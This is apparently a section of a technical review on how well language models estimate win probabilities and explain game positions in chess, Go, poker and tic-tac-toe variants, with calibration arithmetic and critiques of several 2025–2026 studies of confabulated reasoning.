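Estimating a win probability near one half to within 5 percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes about 385 rollouts (3.84 × 0.25/0.0025). Halving the margin takes four times as many, and a margin of one point takes about 9,600. Estimating the difference between two moves' win probabilities to within 5 points takes about 770 rollouts for each move, because both estimates vary.

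The result still depends on who plays the games. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) uses 8.99 million human games to examine chess positions that an engine rates as equal. Even after adjustment for the players' ratings, the results lean toward one side in a repeatable way. A model that gave White 55% in such a position could be right about human games while disagreeing with the engine. Occurrences of these positions are also not all independent. The average game in the dataset passes through 1.8 of the positions, which all share that game's result, so 1,000 occurrences provide less evidence than 1,000 separate games.

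### Error and calibration

The average absolute difference that Kim and colleagues use, also called the mean absolute error, works well when the reference is itself a probability, but badly when it is a single result, counted as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, because a model could lower its error by exaggerating. If a player wins a position 60% of the time, stating 60% gives an expected error of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, but stating 100% gives only 0.40.

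The Brier score avoids this by squaring the differences:

Brier score = average of (stated probability - result)²

Lower scores are better. In the same position, stating the true probability of 60% now gives the best expected score, 0.24, while stating 100% gives 0.40.

If a model assigns a 90% win probability to positions that the player wins half the time, it scores (0.9 - 1)² = 0.01 on each win and (0.9 - 0)² = 0.81 on every other result, for an expected score of 0.41. Of this, (0.9 - 0.5)² = 0.16 measures miscalibration, the gap between the stated probability and how often the player won. The other 0.25 comes from the uncertainty of the results, and a model that correctly assigned 50% would still have it.

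Good calibration alone doesn't make a judgment useful. Suppose a player wins half the positions in a set 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A model that gives 50% for every position is perfectly calibrated, because the player wins half of them overall, and its Brier score is 0.25. A model that gives 90% for the first group and 10% for the second is equally well calibrated but has a better Brier score, 0.09. Tests scored only on which side is better, such as the Breakthrough test in which Feng and colleagues' trained model exceeded 85%, treat 51% and 99% as the same answer.

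### Judging games before anyone plays them

*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested judgments made before any play. It used 121 two-player grid games, most of them new variants of tic-tac-toe that models were unlikely to have encountered in training. One requires seven in a row on a 10x10 board. In another, a player who makes three in a row loses. Some are lopsided, such as a 5x5 game in which the first player needs three in a row and the second needs only two.

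People and models answered two questions about each game, assuming that "both players play reasonably". They gave the probability that the first player would win if the game did not end in a draw, and the probability of a draw. The researchers combined these into an expected payoff, which is the average return for the first player that the answers imply. If w is the first probability and d the second, then

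payoff = (1 - d)(2w - 1)

In one printed answer, DeepSeek's R1 model evaluated a game of six in a row on a 5x10 board. It gave w = 0.6 and d = 0.8, which imply that the first player wins 12% of games, loses 8% and draws 80%, for a payoff of 0.04.

The combined number can hide a large mistake. For seven in a row on the 10x10 board, R1 gave w = 0.05 and d = 0.95. Taken literally, this means that the second player wins 95% of the games that have a winner, which makes little sense because an extra piece never hurts a player in a game like this. R1's wording suggests that its w was the first player's chance of winning across all games, not just those with a winner. But because R1's draw probability is so high, the payoff is only -0.045, close to the zero of an even game.

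Collins and colleagues report sampling each model "with 20 rollouts", which here means 20 repeated answers to the same questions, not simulated games. Roughly 20 people also judged each game. Averaging repeated answers gives a better estimate of the model's typical answer, but it doesn't remove a mistake that appears in every answer.

The researchers could estimate the payoff under best play for 78 of the games. They calculated it directly where possible. For other games, they ran a Monte Carlo tree search program 50 times and accepted the result if all 50 games ended the same way. Every reference value was therefore 1, 0 or -1. Fifty identical results don't prove that the program plays perfectly, only that it plays consistently.

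The table compares the predictions with these values. R-squared is the squared correlation, accuracy is the share of predictions within 0.5 of the best-play value, and deviation is the mean absolute error. "Direct" means the model gave only numbers, and "reasoned" means it wrote a chain of thought first. The last six are reasoning models, whose training encourages long chains of thought.

| Source of the prediction | R-squared | Accuracy | Deviation |
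|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| Simulated random play | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Simulated play with one step of look-ahead | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Simulated play with about five steps | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, direct | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4, direct | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek v3, direct | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
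| Llama 3.1 70B, reasoned | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4, reasoned | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek v3, reasoned | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| o1 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.22 |
| o3 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.15 |

By R-squared, all three direct answers matched best play less closely than simulated games between players choosing squares at random. With a chain of thought, GPT-4 and DeepSeek v3 did about as well as the random simulations, although GPT-4's accuracy did not improve. Most of the reasoning models did much better, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-5 came closer to best play than people did. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are a historical record and are little evidence of current ability.

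The ranking depends partly on the measure. R-squared ignores scale, so predictions that were all exactly a tenth of the right size would score a perfect 1. This is how o3 can have a higher R-squared than Gemini 2.5 Pro and still miss the best-play value by more on average. Tree search's result also looks somewhat better than it should, because tree search supplied some of the reference values.

A low score against best play doesn't always mean the model was wrong, because the question asked about reasonable play. When Collins and colleagues replaced "reasonably" with "optimally", o3's answers came about as close to best play as GPT-5's, so part of their earlier distance came from how o3 had interpreted the question. GPT-5's answers came no closer to best play with the new wording, and the researchers found it hard to make GPT-5 predict how less skilled players would do.

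### How often the models simulate play

A model can predict a payoff by playing out some moves, comparing the game with a familiar one, or calculating from the size of the board. Collins and colleagues used o3 to label the reasoning traces of the three models whose traces were available. In the payoff task, R1 played out some moves in 15.4% of its traces, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 34.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 43.8%. Comparisons with games such as Gomoku (five in a row) appeared in 77% to 83% of traces, and explicit calculations in 38% to 47%.

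Even these rates overstate how often the models completed a simulated game. A trace counted if it described players taking turns and choosing moves in any game, even if the moves were wrong or the game stopped early. The rates could also miss some simulation, because a model might work through moves internally without writing them down. The labels are approximate, since o3 read each trace once and the researchers checked only a small number by hand. Among the three models, those that simulated more often also fit best play more closely, but three models are too few to show that simulation caused the closer fit.

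In one trace, R1 wrote out a simulated game to evaluate three in a row on a board with two rows of ten squares. It had the first player take square 1 in the top row and the second player take square 2. It then repeated the exchange in the bottom row, continued with squares 3 and 4 in the top row, and concluded that every well-played game is a draw.

A single line of play can't prove that, but these replies happen to follow a rule that does. The second player can divide each row into neighboring pairs and answer each move by taking the other square in its pair. Any three squares in a row include a complete pair, so the first player can never occupy all three. R1's conclusion and replies were right, but the rule that makes the replies work never appears in its trace. Much of the trace is about choosing w, which makes no difference to the payoff once d = 1.

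More reasoning sometimes changed the answer completely. In one 5x5 game, three in a row wins, but the first player can use only diagonals. GPT-5's payoff estimates averaged -0.63 at low reasoning, -0.21 at medium and 1.00 at high. The last is correct because the first player can force a win. The first player takes the center, and the second player's reply can interfere with only one of the two diagonals through it. The first player then takes a square next to the center on the other diagonal, threatening to complete a line at either end. The second player can block only one end and has too few pieces to win first.

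The same plan works on a 10x10 board, where GPT-5's answers were -0.74, 0.47 and 0.86. The main comparison used the medium setting, so it doesn't show the model at its best. However, Collins and colleagues found no strong relationship between the amount of reasoning text for a game and the answer's distance from best play.

### Why a better judge can agree less with people

People's average judgments vary from sample to sample, so the researchers estimated the highest agreement any prediction could reach by comparing two halves of the participants, which gave an R-squared of 0.82. The judgments of OpenAI's models got closer to people's from GPT-4 to o3, but GPT-5's were further from people's and closer to best play.

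Some of this follows from arithmetic. On the 78 games, the R-squared between human judgments and best-play values is 0.62, so a model that gave exactly the best-play values would have the same R-squared with human judgments. As a model's judgments approach the best-play values, its R-squared with human judgments must approach 0.62, even if it was higher before.

*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of how people judge games, based on comparing the payoff judgments of 238 people with those of several simulated players. The player that matched people best looked only one step ahead, weighed its own progress against blocking the opponent, and estimated the payoff from about six quick games. Its R-squared with people's judgments was 0.81, compared with 0.65 for a player that searched about five steps ahead,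 0.60 for tree search and 0.47 for random play. People's judgments therefore resemble the results of sensible but short-sighted play.

In a 3x3 game where the first player opens with two pieces, the first player can force a win. They take the center and a corner, which forces the second player to block the opposite corner, and then take another corner to threaten two lines at once. GPT-5 estimated the payoff as 1 at every reasoning setting, while people's estimates averaged 0.54. If neither player is likely to see the whole plan, the human estimate may better predict how games turn out.

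### The same position in another form

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, looked for errors by changing how a chess position appears without changing its value. If the model's score changes, at least one of the two scores must be wrong. They tested six models on about 3,000 positions. They rotated the board, reflected it from left to right, exchanged the colors, and replaced FEN with a description in words. They rotated only positions without pawns, because pawns move in one direction.

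The table gives average differences in centipawns. The first column compares the models with Stockfish, and the others compare each model's scores for the two versions of a position.

| Model | Error against Stockfish | Rotation | Reflection | Color exchange | FEN or words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 330 | 627 | 196 | 199 | 62 |
| GPT-5.1 | 362 | 2,531 | 181 | 217 | 48 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 394 | 726 | 95 | 368 | 36 |
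| DeepSeek Chat | 443 | 997 | 235 | 254 | 121 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 595 | 855 | 747 | 777 | 261 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 736 | 1,047 | 517 | 786 | 476 |

Even the smallest error against Stockfish, 330 centipawns, is large in a close game. Under the Lichess formula, it is the difference between a level position and one with a 77% win rate. Rotation caused the largest differences for every model, and by far the largest for GPT-5.1, which was otherwise among the more stable models. Song and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.1 relies more on familiar descriptions of positions than on how the pieces relate to one another.

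In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked models for moves in well-known openings, in positions reached by random moves, and in positions with pieces scattered over the board. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all at low reasoning settings, chose worse moves and made illegal moves more often as the positions became less familiar. This supports the idea that familiarity matters, although choosing a move is a different task from stating a position's value.

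The size of the rotation effect is harder to interpret, because centipawns exaggerate differences between winning scores. Under the Lichess formula, +871 is a 96% win rate and +8,500 is almost 100%, so a difference of 7,629 centipawns amounts to only 4 percentage points. Positions without pawns are often won for one side, and a model that expresses "winning" as +900 before the rotation and +10,000 after it would look extremely unstable. Converting the scores to win rates before averaging would have separated these cases from real changes in the evaluation.

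In the study's most dramatic example, White can capture Black's queen with a pawn. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave White +8,500, then -30,000 after the colors were exchanged, which Song and colleagues describe as a collapse from victory to defeat. But after the exchange, Black is the one who can capture a queen. Under the paper's own method, a score from White's side should then change sign, so -30,000 correctly indicates that Black is winning. It would be a serious error only if the model had given its score from the perspective of the side to move.

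The written procedure for this test also swaps the colors without turning the board around. If followed literally, it would turn White's pawns on their starting squares into black pawns one step from promotion, so the two positions would not be equivalent. In a fifth test, omitted from the table, the researchers assumed that positions one move apart should get similar scores, although they had deliberately selected pairs that Stockfish scored very differently. The results for rotation and for descriptions in words don't depend on these choices, so they are more useful.

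Song and colleagues also gave the models 500 impossible positions, such as boards with touching kings or pawns on the first rank. These positions have no value, so the correct response is to refuse to score them. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 96% of them, though it was among the less accurate models on legal positions. GPT-5.1 rejected 90% and DeepSeek Chat only 44%.

### Confidence about a hidden piece

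Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, tested probabilities about a hidden fact instead of the game's result. In Joshi's chess variant, a player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. This is the king at first, but from the fourth turn each player can secretly transfer royal status to another piece, and can do so again 15 moves later. On every turn, the model chose a move and stated probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was. The program recorded the true location, so Joshi could check the probabilities afterward.

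The main test used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model, in 80 games against a fixed program. The model captured 62 pieces that it had given a probability of 0.5 or more of being royal. Only one was royal (none of 22 in the first batch and one of 40 in the second). If the model had been calibrated, at least 31 would have been. The Brier score for captures was 0.1445, about seven times the 0.0203 that the model would have scored by dividing the probability equally among the opponent's remaining pieces. Captures with a stated probability of 0.5 or more accounted for about 99% of the difference.

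The royal piece was very hard for any method to locate because the opponent transferred royal status at nearly random times. Even a hand-built tracker with access to the game's internal state did not reliably beat assigning every piece the same probability. The model's mistake was therefore overconfidence, since it could have given each piece a low probability.

Stronger models did better, but in much smaller samples. GPT-5 mini was right in 2 of 14 confident captures, Gemini 3 Flash in 7 of 24, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 8. The 95% interval for Gemini 3.1 Pro runs from about 22% to 79%, so it could be well or poorly calibrated. With a larger output limit, Gemini 3 Flash was right in 4 of 10. Flash-Lite had also been the worst calibrated of 15 models in a separate test of general questions, so its 1 in 62 is a poor guide to language models as a group.

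The game results would not have revealed the problem. In one game, Flash-Lite gave two squares 70% and 20% probabilities of holding the royal piece and gave a third square none. It then captured the piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons and won, because that piece was the royal one.

### Values that guide a search

A language model can also learn values directly from an engine. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model only on text records of chess, Hex, Connect Four and a chess variant with shuffled starting positions. For chess, they converted Stockfish's scores to win rates with the Lichess formula and divided the range from 0% to 100% into 64 intervals of about 1.6 percentage points. Each interval had its own symbol, and the model predicted a value by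 choosing one of these symbols.

The model assigns a probability to every win-rate interval, which provides more information than a single number. In one example, it put almost all the probability for a quiet rook move between 40% and 45%, but spread the probability for a risky bishop sacrifice over low, middle and high win rates. When many moves will probably lead to a draw, the average of each distribution can favor a move with a slightly better chance of winning, whereas the single most likely interval would make the moves look equal.

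Schultz and colleagues used these values in Monte Carlo tree search, taking the model's estimate at the end of each line instead of playing out the rest of the game. The system reached grandmaster level while considering roughly 100 to 1,000 possibilities per move, compared with about 10,000 simulations for the earlier program AlphaZero. An untrained reader could not have obtained such values by asking a general model of the time, so the direct training made a large difference.

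The model's playing strength shows that its values rank moves well, but not that they are calibrated. The training targets were converted engine scores, so the model would not necessarily win 60% of the positions it rated at 60%. The values alone also miss some tactics. In another printed position, the model gave its highest value to one move, but a version trained to search found that only a different move won. When many moves had a win rate near 100%, a player guided by values alone could play on without ever giving checkmate, so Schultz and colleagues also trained the model to name the engine's preferred move.

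Other systems prompt a general model for a number without training it to estimate values. In *LLM-First Search* (Herr, Rocktäschel and Raileanu, 2025), GPT-4o and o3-mini rated the available steps in Sudoku and in Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. The system followed the best-rated step and stored the others by rating, and the model could return to one of them later. The researchers also tested a version of Monte Carlo tree search that used the model's estimate instead of a rollout. Their own method matched or beat the alternatives.

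Such a system can work with badly calibrated numbers. If it always follows the best-rated step, only the order of the ratings matters, so it would make the same choices if the model doubled or halved every win probability. Monte Carlo tree search is more sensitive to the actual values because it averages them and weighs them against a bonus for steps it has rarely tried. Solving a puzzle with either method doesn't show that the stated probabilities were right.

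### Results from late 2026

Tests of newer general models have mostly measured how well they play. *Game Arena* (2026) records each chess move but ranks models by their results in chess, poker and Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes Queen, a chess-trained language model that rated more than 600 points above GPT-5.6 Sol. That gap gives Queen an expected score of about 97% in games between them. Each model played only 32 games, but the difference is too large for sampling error to explain. Neither result shows how often a general model wins from positions where its stated chance of winning is 70%.

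*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) compares the win rates stated by a language model trained to play Go with a reference. Atari is a threat to capture stones on the next move, and a move is sente if the opponent has to answer it. The researchers built positions in which they knew which of two candidate moves was better. The model rated one move above 50% and the other below in 9% to 25% of cases.

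In these cases, the model ranked clearly inferior moves below better ones 90% to 97% of the time. It did much worse when a tempting move only resembled a strong atari. It preferred the better alternative in only 19.5% of cases when the tempting move was not an atari at all, and in 46.7% when the move was an atari that the opponent could ignore. The model tended to give the tempting move a higher win rate when it had also labeled the move as atari, even when the label was false.

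## False reasons for a judgment

A hallucinated justification is a reason that cites pieces, moves, threats or games that do not exist, such as the Go model's false atari. It can accompany a good judgment or a bad one.

A poor estimate is different from a false reason. Suppose a model gives White a 70% chance of winning a level position. It may have read the board correctly, and correcting the estimate takes an engine or many rollouts. If the model also says White has a knight on f5 when f5 is empty, a glance at the board reveals the error. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It instructs a language model to score factual errors in another model's reasoning and ignore strategic differences, such as raising where others would call. But its instructions also count a misstated chance of winning as a factual error. It makes more sense to treat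 a wrong probability as a poor estimate, unless the model bases it on cards or moves that don't exist.

### Five kinds of false reason

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) includes a training example in which Meta's Llama 4 Maverick describes pieces that are not on the squares it names and considers illegal moves. The model analyzes a chess position for Black and recommends moving a knight from b8 to c6. Its analysis puts Black's king on e7, but the king is on f7, and mentions a rook on f8, where Black has a bishop. It then considers moving from g7 to g6 and from d7 to d5, although both starting squares are empty.

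Giving a model a list of the legal moves doesn't always prevent such errors. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), models sometimes chose an illegal move even when that list was already in their context.

In a poker record in *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash bet partly because of a flush draw it did not have. It reported holding an ace and a six of the same suit. The shared cards were the queen of diamonds, the four of hearts, the seven of clubs and the six of diamonds, with one more to come. The model cited its "nut flush draw potential", meaning a chance to complete the best possible set of five cards in one suit. But its own six could not be a diamond, so it had at most three cards of any suit and could not reach five with one more card. Its other reason, a small pair, was true. The flush may still have been possible before the six of diamonds appeared, in which case the model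 repeated a reason that no longer applied.

A model can also write that a game is over while legal moves remain, as in the two chess positions discussed below, or cite evidence it was not given, such as the imaginary variations in the Breakthrough evaluation.

### Why a correct verdict does not vouch for its reasons

A model asked which side is better has only two answers to choose from, so it can be right half the time even if its reasons have nothing to do with the board. Choosing a good move is harder, but a model can also do that for false reasons. Dionisopoulos and colleagues kept the text about the knight move because the move was good enough, then used such texts to train a smaller model. They did not filter by the reasons, so the smaller model learned from the false ones too.

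Queen, the chess-trained language model from *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, shows the same weakness at a much higher level of play. Its developers had it explain the positions after three candidate moves, and a second model merged these explanations into one for the current position. They trained the next version of Queen on merged explanations whose main line passed a comparison by Stockfish. That comparison did not check whether the forks, pins and other patterns in the text were real.

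On 1,000 positions from human games, Queen's first move avoided a serious mistake 97.1% of the time, compared with 86.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But on a scale from 1 to 5 for accurate use of chess concepts, Queen scored 2.76 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3.61. GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge and may have favored its own writing, but it also gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.30, well above Queen. The developers suspect that false patterns pass from one version of Queen to the next through the merged explanations.

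A model's reasons can also be true but irrelevant to its answer. In another example from Dionisopoulos and colleagues, a trained model considers moving its king to f2, recommends activating its rooks, and then answers with b2 to b3, a move it has not discussed. Its remarks about the king and rooks could all be true without supporting that move.

### Illegal moves in chess reasoning

Dionisopoulos and colleagues studied how training texts affect a model's later reasoning. They trained copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on different mixtures of chess texts, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only outcomes on chess tasks, such as playing a strong move or listing a piece's legal moves.

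The test for false statements used 400 reasoning traces from each model. Llama 4 Maverick extracted from each trace every move the model had named for its own side and every piece it had mentioned, with the piece's square. A chess program then checked these lists against the board.

The table gives the share of named moves that were legal, before and after reinforcement learning (RL). It also gives the average rank of the moves the models finally played, from 0 (the worst legal move) to 1 (the best). Row labels give the main component of the training texts.

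| Training texts | Named moves that were legal | Average rank of moves played |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model's analyses, one task | 33% → 76% | 0.63 → 0.52 |
| Larger model's analyses, four tasks | 35% → 57% | 0.63 → 0.60 |
| Engine searches written out in words | 34% → 45% | 0.61 → 0.53 |
| Factual questions about the board | 39% → 63% | 0.59 → 0.54 |
| Explanations of engine lines | 35% → 52% | 0.60 → 0.54 |
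| Best moves | 41% → 86% | 0.64 → 0.71 |
| Best lines of several moves | 38% → 68% | 0.62 → 0.63 |
| Best moves, mixed with other texts | 53% → 80% | 0.60 → 0.71 |
| Best lines, mixed with other texts | 44% → 80% | 0.60 → 0.64 |
| Best moves, mixed, longer training | 48% → 83% | 0.62 → 0.82 |
| Best lines, mixed, longer training | 48% → 88% | 0.60 → 0.75 |
| Both longer mixtures in turn | 47% → 90% | 0.58 → 0.83 |

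Before any of this training, only 12% of the moves that Qwen named were legal. Reinforcement learning raised the share for every mixture, even though nothing rewarded legal moves in the reasoning.

Training a model on accurate texts did not guarantee accurate reasoning. A program wrote the engine-search texts, so they contained no invented pieces or moves, yet the model trained on them had the highest rate of illegal moves, 55%. The researchers found that a small model soon memorized the stock phrases in these texts, after which the texts taught it less about chess.

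Across the 12 models after reinforcement learning, fewer illegal moves usually went with better play (the correlation between the two columns is about 0.8). But five of them played lower-ranked moves than before reinforcement learning, while naming fewer illegal ones. The contrast is largest for the model in the first row. It had learned to play safe moves that achieve little and are easy to name correctly, such as pushing a pawn at the edge of the board or moving a rook back and forth. These rose from 4% to 55% of its answers. Its average rank is also hard to compare over time, because the average covers only legal answers, which rose from 34% to 82% of the total.

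The researchers also found that models with more legal moves in their reasoning before reinforcement learning performed better after it. So did models that started out playing better. The comparison included few models, and several were trained on overlapping texts, so it can't show that truthful reasoning caused the later improvement.

Dionisopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that their check may wrongly penalize future moves. A plan to push a pawn from a2 to a4 and then to a5 is legitimate, but the second move is illegal on the current board. The check can also mark the opponent's replies as illegal. They found such cases rare.

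One result suggests that the problem may be larger for some models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered 99.5% of factual questions about the board correctly and played a legal move 94% of the time. Yet the check counted only 70% of the moves in its reasoning as legal, a lower share than for several of the trained 7-billion-parameter models. The model may have looked further ahead, or named some moves to reject them. The percentages are therefore more reliable for comparing similar models than for ranking different ones.

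The legality of the moves is also a poor guide to whether the reasoning supports the answer. The researchers had gpt-oss-120b rate the reasoning from 1 to 10 for effectiveness, efficiency and faithfulness, with instructions to ignore factual accuracy. Untrained Qwen averaged 6.3, higher than any of the trained models, although 88% of the moves it named were illegal. With longer training on best moves, the average fell from 5.0 to 2.2 during reinforcement learning, as the answers became less consistent with the reasoning. With longer training on best lines, it stayed near 5. Small differences mean little, because gpt-oss-120b's faithfulness ratings correlated with those of two of the researchers at only 0.68 and 0.43.

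### Two false checkmates

In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on about 12,000 chess positions with written explanations. Each explanation had sections on king safety, checks, captures, threats and possible improvements. The model then gave a move or announced checkmate.

In a second version, the model wrote nothing for the first two sections, which would have covered whether the king was in check, so its text began with captures. A language model normally turns its internal state, a long list of numbers, into a word and then takes that word as input. Here the state went straight back into the model four times without becoming a word. Researchers call this latent reasoning, and they call each returned state a latent thought.

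Kshirsagar trained both versions with reinforcement learning. Making an illegal move or falsely announcing checkmate scored -1, while a legal move scored between 0 and 1 depending on how close it came to Stockfish's choice. The test used 100 positions, none of them checkmate. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that a false checkmate never also counts as a legal move.

| Model | Legal moves | False checkmates | Legal share of the moves given |
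|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 38 | 28 | 53% |
| Written reasoning, after RL | 52 | 0 | 52% |
| Partly silent reasoning | 48 | 19 | 59% |
| Partly silent reasoning, after RL | 61 | 0 | 61% |

The last column suggests that the increase in legal moves and the end of false checkmates, which Kshirsagar presents as two gains, are mostly the same gain. Once the models stopped announcing checkmate, they had to give a move, and the share of their moves that were legal stayed about the same. Throughout, the models matched Stockfish's first choice in only 9% or 10% of positions, about what random legal moves would achieve.

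The models probably did not learn to recognize checkmate either. Kshirsagar took the positions for reinforcement learning from a collection in which each had a best move. A checkmated player has no moves, so none of these positions was checkmate, and a model that announced it would always have lost points. Kshirsagar acknowledges that the test can't show whether any of the models would recognize a real checkmate.

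Before reinforcement learning, the partly silent model described both boards below as checkmate. White's pieces are in capitals, N stands for a knight, and it is Black's move on both.

```
Board A                 Board B
8  r . . . r . k .      8  . . . . . . . .
7  p p . . R . B p      7  . . . . . . . R
6  . . . b B . p .      6  . p . . . p . .
5  . . p . n . . .      5  . . . . r . . .
4  . . . . p . P .      4  . P . . . . . .
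3  . . . . . . . P      3  P k . K . . P .
2  P P P . K . . .      2  . . r . . P . P
1  . . . . . . . R      1  . . . R . . . .
   a b c d e f g h         a b c d e f g h
```

For both boards, the model wrote that material was irrelevant because the game was over. It then wrote that a white rook, on e7 for board A and on h7 for board B, "delivers a perpetual check, trapping the Black King with no escape or defense". Both rooks are on those squares, so a program that checked only pieces and squares would accept the sentence. But a perpetual check is an endless series of checks that leads to a draw, so the phrase contradicts the verdict regardless of the position.

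On board A, Black is in check from the bishop on e6, not from the rook. The bishop on g7 covers f8 and h8, and the rook on e7 protects that bishop and guards f7, so the king cannot move. Black's only legal move is to block the check by moving the knight from e5 to f7, which a hurried human player could miss.

The model wrote that Black was in check and had no legal moves on Board B, which would make the position checkmate. Both claims are false, because no white piece attacks Black's king on b3 and Black has many legal moves, including capturing the pawn on a3 with the king.

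### What the repeated wording shows

Kshirsagar calls this pattern templated confabulation. On this account, the model falls back on a memorized explanation and fills in a piece and a square, without reasoning about the particular board. To test whether the pair was typical, Kshirsagar compared 96 false announcements using a measure of text similarity:

similarity = 2M / T

M is the number of matching characters, and T is the total number of characters in both texts. False announcements about different boards had an average similarity of 0.68. Ordinary explanations of moves on different boards averaged 0.27, even though they used the same section headings.

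The result is good evidence that the model used stock wording, but weaker evidence that it ignored the board, because the texts in one group all announce the same verdict while those in the other recommend different moves. Correct announcements of checkmate might be just as similar, but the test positions provided none to compare.

The measure also gives little weight to the words that depend on the board. "The rook on e7 gives mate" and "The rook on h7 gives mate" have a similarity of 0.96, although one could be true and the other false. In the two examples, the model put the right piece on the right square, so its output depended at least partly on each board. It also generated a claim of checkmate for only 19 of the 100 boards, so something about those positions must have prompted the claim.

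Board B is stronger evidence than the similarity score, because no plausible reading of the position has the black king in check. Kshirsagar does not report how many of the 19 positions were like board A, with a king in check and almost no moves, and how many were like board B. Positions like A would suggest a careless reading of the board, while positions like B would suggest that the phrase had little connection to the position.

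### Replacing the silent thoughts

Kshirsagar then checked whether the partly silent model used its latent thoughts at all, by running six versions of a test that either kept the four thoughts or replaced them with something else. Kshirsagar also ran a larger test, with 1,000 positions, on the model after reinforcement learning.

| In place of the four thoughts | Legal before RL | Legal after RL | Legal after RL, 1,000 positions | False checkmates before RL |
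|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48% | 58% | 56.7% | 19 |
| One average thought for every board | 48% | 58% | 56.5% | 20 |
| Random numbers of the same overall size | 48% | 60% | 55.5% | 17 |
| Nothing, with the positions removed | 44% | 57% | 54.7% | 22 |
| Padding symbols | 39% | 53% | 46.1% | 18 |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% | 11.3% | 0 |

The 58% in the first row comes from the same model that scored 61% in the main test. Kshirsagar attributes the difference to small numerical variations between runs.

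An average thought or random numbers worked as well as the real thoughts. Removing the thoughts made the results slightly worse, though this was clear only in the larger test. Padding did more damage, probably because the model had learned to ignore padding symbols and now had to process them. Zeros, which were unlike anything in its training, mostly broke the output.

The latent thoughts barely changed from board to board. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.99 both before and after reinforcement learning (a value of 1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction). Kshirsagar used a tool that predicts upcoming words from a model's internal state. The tool identified the next piece about 94% of the time in ordinary written analysis but produced almost nothing coherent from the latent thoughts.

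The false checkmates therefore did not depend on what the silent thoughts contained. This doesn't show that the model ignored the position, because it could still read the board in its prompt while writing. It also doesn't show whether the written reasons affected the answer, because Kshirsagar changed only the silent thoughts.

Kshirsagar concludes that reinforcement learning made the model more robust by changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The evidence for greater robustness is mixed. With zeros, the later model kept 16% of its legal moves and the earlier one 2%, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But the two lost similar numbers of legal moves, 49 for the later model and 47 for the earlier one. Most of the change in the weights, 86% by squared size, was in the layers that process each position in the text separately, rather than those that combine information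 across positions.

A further experiment allowed reinforcement learning to adjust the thoughts directly. The share of legal moves rose only from 44% to 50%, and 15 false checkmates remained. Each result comes from a single training run, so another run might give somewhat different numbers.

Although the smaller test found no false checkmates after reinforcement learning, the larger one found five in 1,000 positions, so the error had become rare but had not disappeared.

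### Newer models and poker

More capable models make fewer elementary mistakes about the board, but some still make many. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) used a program to check models' answers to seven types of chess question, such as whether one piece could capture another or whether a move would give check. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was wrong 0.3% of the time when it could reason first and 48.3% when it could not. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong 24.7% of the time with reasoning, and 48% of the time on questions about the board after one or two imagined moves. These were direct questions, so the rates don't show how often the models give false reasons when they write their own analysis.

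Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of false evidence in the prompt by showing the models a correct board together with a FEN line in which two pieces were swapped. GPT-5.5's error rate with reasoning rose from 0.3% to 4.0%, and that of OpenAI's o3 rose from 2.0% to 6.0%. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) reports that in written chess commentary, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 largely avoided misplacing pieces but still lost track of positions several moves ahead.

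Language models also get simple facts wrong in poker. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, had language models play 5,000 hands each against a very strong poker program and explain their decisions. The best of them, GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting, misread about 2% of its own hands, or roughly 100 in the match. It usually mistook two cards of the same suit for cards of different suits, or the reverse. The mistake typically occurred at the start of a hand and persisted until the end, so several later decisions could rest on cards the model did not have. Every language model in the study made such errors.

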